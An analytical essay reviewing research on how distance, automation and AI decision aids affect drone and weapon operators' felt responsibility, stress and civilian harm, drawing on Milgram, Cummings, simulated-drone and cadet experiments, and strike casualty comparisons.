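Arkin wants machines without fear or anger, but he also warns of "numbed killing" by remote operators who feel too little. Drawing on the psychologist Dave Grossman, he argues that people who kill from far enough away can pretend their victims aren't human and so feel no regret. Arkin presents this as a failing of human soldiers, but it applies at least as much to a commander who launches an autonomous weapon, since the commander may never see the victims.

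Mary Cummings, who studies how people work with automation, attributes part of the problem to the equipment. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings (2006) describes a *moral buffer*, such as a screen or an automated recommendation, that lets people distance themselves from their actions. She distinguishes this from *moral disengagement*, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the mental habits, such as shifting responsibility, that let people do harm without feeling at fault. The buffer makes disengagement easier. For example, an operator who clicks "approve" beside a box that software has drawn can think that the software chose the target.

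Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe the same thing from the operator's side, as a tendency to make decisions that minimize guilt. They point out that sharing the blame with a machine may protect an operator from moral injury. If so, an interface that lets operators share blame could reduce their distress while also making them less careful.

Cummings's main evidence is Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, in which an authority told people to give electric shocks to a "learner", played by an actor, who made mistakes in a memory test. By her account, 70% refused when they could see the learner, but only 35% when the learner was out of sight and contact. The experiments are relevant to an operator who doubts an order, but much less relevant to honest mistakes, because Milgram's subjects knew whom they were hurting.

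### Experiments on harming from a distance

Abraham Rutchick and his colleagues asked people to kill ladybugs with a machine that, unknown to them, was fake. People in the same room as the insects tried to kill fewer than people who worked the machine remotely, according to Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier*. Believing the machine was in another state rather than another room made no significant difference. If the same holds for killing people, moving a crew from Qatar to Nevada would have little effect, and what the crew can see would have more.

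A blurred picture may make operators less restrained, as well as less able to recognize what they see. Nautilus' *How We're Becoming Bigger Jerks Online* describes experiments in which people divided money more selfishly when their partner's face was blurred.

Delegating an act to a machine may itself affect conduct. Holistic News' *AI Teaches Us to Cheat. Scientists Discover a Disturbing Mechanism* reports on 13 experiments with over 8,000 people, who cheated significantly more often when they could delegate the cheating to AI. They broke the rules more readily the less they had to explain to the machine. A commander who tells a drone to find fuel tanks also states a goal without having to say who may be standing beside them. But cheating and selfishness are very different from killing, and soldiers act under laws and orders that these participants didn't have.

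### Crews who see their victims

Drone crews may watch a person for days and can be distressed by bystanders' deaths, so the image of them as numbed killers doesn't fit very well. A drone pilot in Mind Matters' *Will killer drones make killing easier?* (2018) rejects the phrase "Play Station Mentality" and says the work felt much like piloting a fast jet. One pilot's description of himself is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the survey findings.

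Distress after a strike, however, is poor evidence of restraint before it. A crew can be horrified by deaths that it did nothing to prevent. A close view doesn't guarantee mercy either, because a clear picture helps operators hit civilians when ordered to, as well as spare them. The pilot of a first-person-view drone steers by its camera, often right up to the target. Just Security's *Drones Are Changing How Wars Harm Civilians* reports that these drones were the leading cause of civilian casualties in Ukraine for several months in 2025, and that Russian forces have used drones to attack civilians directly.

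### Civilian harm from drones and crewed aircraft

If distance made crews careless, drones might harm more civilians than crewed aircraft. Larry Lewis, an adviser to the US military, compared the two in Afghanistan using classified records from mid-2010 to mid-2011. Drone engagements were "ten times more likely to result in civilian casualties", according to a later CNA report quoted by Just Security. The number of casualties per incident was about the same, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder*. If an "incident" means an engagement that harmed civilians, drone engagements harmed civilians more often, but not in greater numbers each time.

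The tenfold gap doesn't isolate the effect of the crew's state of mind. The two kinds of aircraft may have had different missions, and CNA cautions that the type of aircraft doesn't settle the matter. *Drones and civilian casualties in Afghanistan* (Geographical Imaginations, 2013) notes that the period also followed new measures to reduce civilian casualties from air operations and coincided with a steep rise in drone strikes. Either could have affected drones and jets differently. Jet pilots are also far from the people below, so the comparison doesn't show how distant crews differ from close ones.

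An even larger estimate is much less reliable. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Micah Zenko and Amelia May Wolf concluded that drone strikes were roughly thirty times more likely to kill a civilian than strikes by crewed aircraft. They compared drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia with bombing in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan. Just Security objects that they counted whole strikes for drones but individual bombs and missiles for crewed aircraft. If each drone strike fired three missiles, counting missiles on both sides would cut the ratio from thirty to ten. They also used a very low Pentagon casualty count that covered only Iraq and Syria, and the two sides of the comparison covered different periods. According to figures in the South China Morning Post, about 7% of the "crewed" total came from drones.

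E-International Relations gives the ratio as 35 in another version of the comparison and as over 59 with official casualty figures. The ratio varies too much with the choice of data to show how carefully crews behaved.

### An overseer with only one option

A machine can also weaken a person's sense of responsibility without distancing them further from the result. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested this with 274 people who supervised a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten 40-second flights. When the drone got into trouble, six possible actions appeared, and the participant had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. An AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving participants with six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group.

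In the first nine flights, the AI always left the correct action available. In the last flight, every action led to a crash, so every participant experienced at least one. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale. They also rated the responsibility of the AI system and its developer, and answered questions about whether they had caused the crash and could have foreseen it.

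People with one option felt less responsible than people with two, four or six. They also saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash, and felt they knew less about it. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among the other three groups, so two options were enough to preserve it. Ratings of the developer did not differ between groups. The paper's abstract reports no change in ratings of the AI, but its results include a significant difference between the one-option and six-option groups.

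Participants could not have prevented the final crash, whatever options they had. If they were thinking of that crash when they answered, being allowed to choose made those with several options feel responsible for something they could not control. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer such "pseudo-choices". A weapon that let its operator choose only between striking now and striking in one minute might make the operator feel responsible without making anyone safer.

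The one-option group made the most correct decisions, as expected, because the AI had removed every wrong action. The experiment therefore can't show whether people who feel less responsible become careless. Testing that would require the AI to sometimes remove the right action, so that researchers could see who noticed. Participants rejected all the actions in fewer than 2% of decisions, but doing so couldn't save the drone, whereas refusing a strike can prevent civilian deaths. The questionnaire also covered stress and exhaustion, but the paper doesn't report the answers.

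### Cadets who felt less responsible

Military trainees show a similar fall in felt responsibility. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (2023), Salatino, Prével and colleagues had 31 Belgian cadets play drone operators. A grid showed groups of allied troops and, in two-thirds of trials, one enemy. If the cadets left the enemy alone, five allies would die. In the difficult trials, attacking had a 10% to 50% chance of killing 10, 20 or 30 allies instead.

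The cadets did the task with basic visual help, with a scale that showed the risk, and with a machine that recommended whether to attack. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average sense of responsibility was 84 with basic help, 72 with the risk scale and 59 with recommendations. The researchers had expected cadets to attack more often as the machine did more, but the attack rate didn't change significantly.

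The attack rate could have stayed the same even if the cadets had stopped thinking. The machine recommended whichever choice had the lower expected losses, which meant attacking in seven of the 15 difficult combinations and holding fire in seven, with one tie. A cadet who followed the machine blindly would therefore attack in about half of the difficult trials, and the cadets attacked in 54% of them anyway. The recommendations were also always right by the experiment's own standard, so blind obedience did no harm.

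In a later experiment, participants' decisions involved risks to civilians and infrastructure as well as allies. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, found that 36 Belgian cadets and officers rated their responsibility at 75 without AI and 69 with it. Cutting decision time from 15 seconds to four lowered the rating from 73 to 71. Both drops were small, and the participants still felt largely responsible. The researchers report no effect of AI on how often participants attacked.

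Advice can nevertheless change how much civilian harm people are willing to accept. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human assistant. The cadets then divided deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. Sacrificing the civilians led to fewer deaths overall. After the assistant advised minimizing total deaths, 30 cadets changed their answers, and the group moved towards sacrificing more civilians. When the assistant then advised protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed their answers again.

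Cadets changed 49% of their answers after advice from a robot and 48% after advice from a human. Every cadet received advice, so some might have changed their answers without it. But if advice has even part of this effect in a real headquarters, whoever writes the software's recommendations will influence how many civilian deaths its users accept.

### Responsibility shared among people

Armies divided responsibility between people who give orders and people who follow them long before they had software. In *Only giving orders?*, people pressed a key that might give someone a shock, then judged how long it took for a tone to follow. The delay tends to seem shorter to people who feel they caused the result. It seemed longer to people following orders than to people choosing freely, and those who gave the orders also showed a reduced sense of having caused the result. Salatino and colleagues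 used a similar test with cadets in 2023. Help from a machine did not significantly change how long the delay seemed, although the cadets said they felt less responsible.

There is some evidence that people check better when they are held accountable. Cummings describes a flight-simulation experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in which people who had to justify their performance made fewer errors of both commission and omission with an automated aid. An armed force can more easily require people to justify their decisions than make them feel morally responsible for them.

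Cummings also suggests involving as few people as possible in each decision, because people make less effort in groups. This conflicts with adding a second reviewer, though one is probably still worth having if they bring other information.

### From automation to conduct

Automation might improve conduct by lowering stress, but it also affects conduct directly, by changing what operators see, what advice they get and how responsible they feel.

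| Link | Evidence from military personnel | Measured in working weapon crews? |
|---|---|---|
| Distance lowers stress | Less diagnosed PTSD in US Army drone operators than in other soldiers | Yes, but the groups differ in other ways |
| Automation lowers stress | No direct comparison | No |
| Stress worsens conduct | Surveys of ground troops and shooting experiments with soldiers | No |
| Machine help lowers felt responsibility | Simulations with Belgian cadets and officers | No |
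| Feeling less responsible worsens conduct | No clear test | No |
| Machine advice changes decisions | Simulations with cadets and Israeli personnel | No |
| Distance increases civilian harm | Afghan strike records | Yes, but missions may differ |

Nobody appears to have measured, in the same people, both how automation affects exhaustion and how exhaustion affects approvals of wrongful attacks. A large drop in exhaustion could easily produce a much smaller drop in those approvals. Suppose, using invented numbers, that automation halves the share of operators who are exhausted, from 40% to 20%. If exhausted operators approve 15% of the wrongful attacks that software proposes and rested ones approve 10%, the overall rate falls only from 12% to 11%. If operators also feel less responsible, and this makes all of them a tenth more likely to approve a wrongful attack, the rate rises to 12.1%.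 A small loss of care could therefore cancel the benefit of less exhaustion.

A force might lower operators' stress by hiding the victims from them or letting them blame the machine, but this could lead to more harm to the people they target. Extra crews and steadier shifts wouldn't carry that risk.
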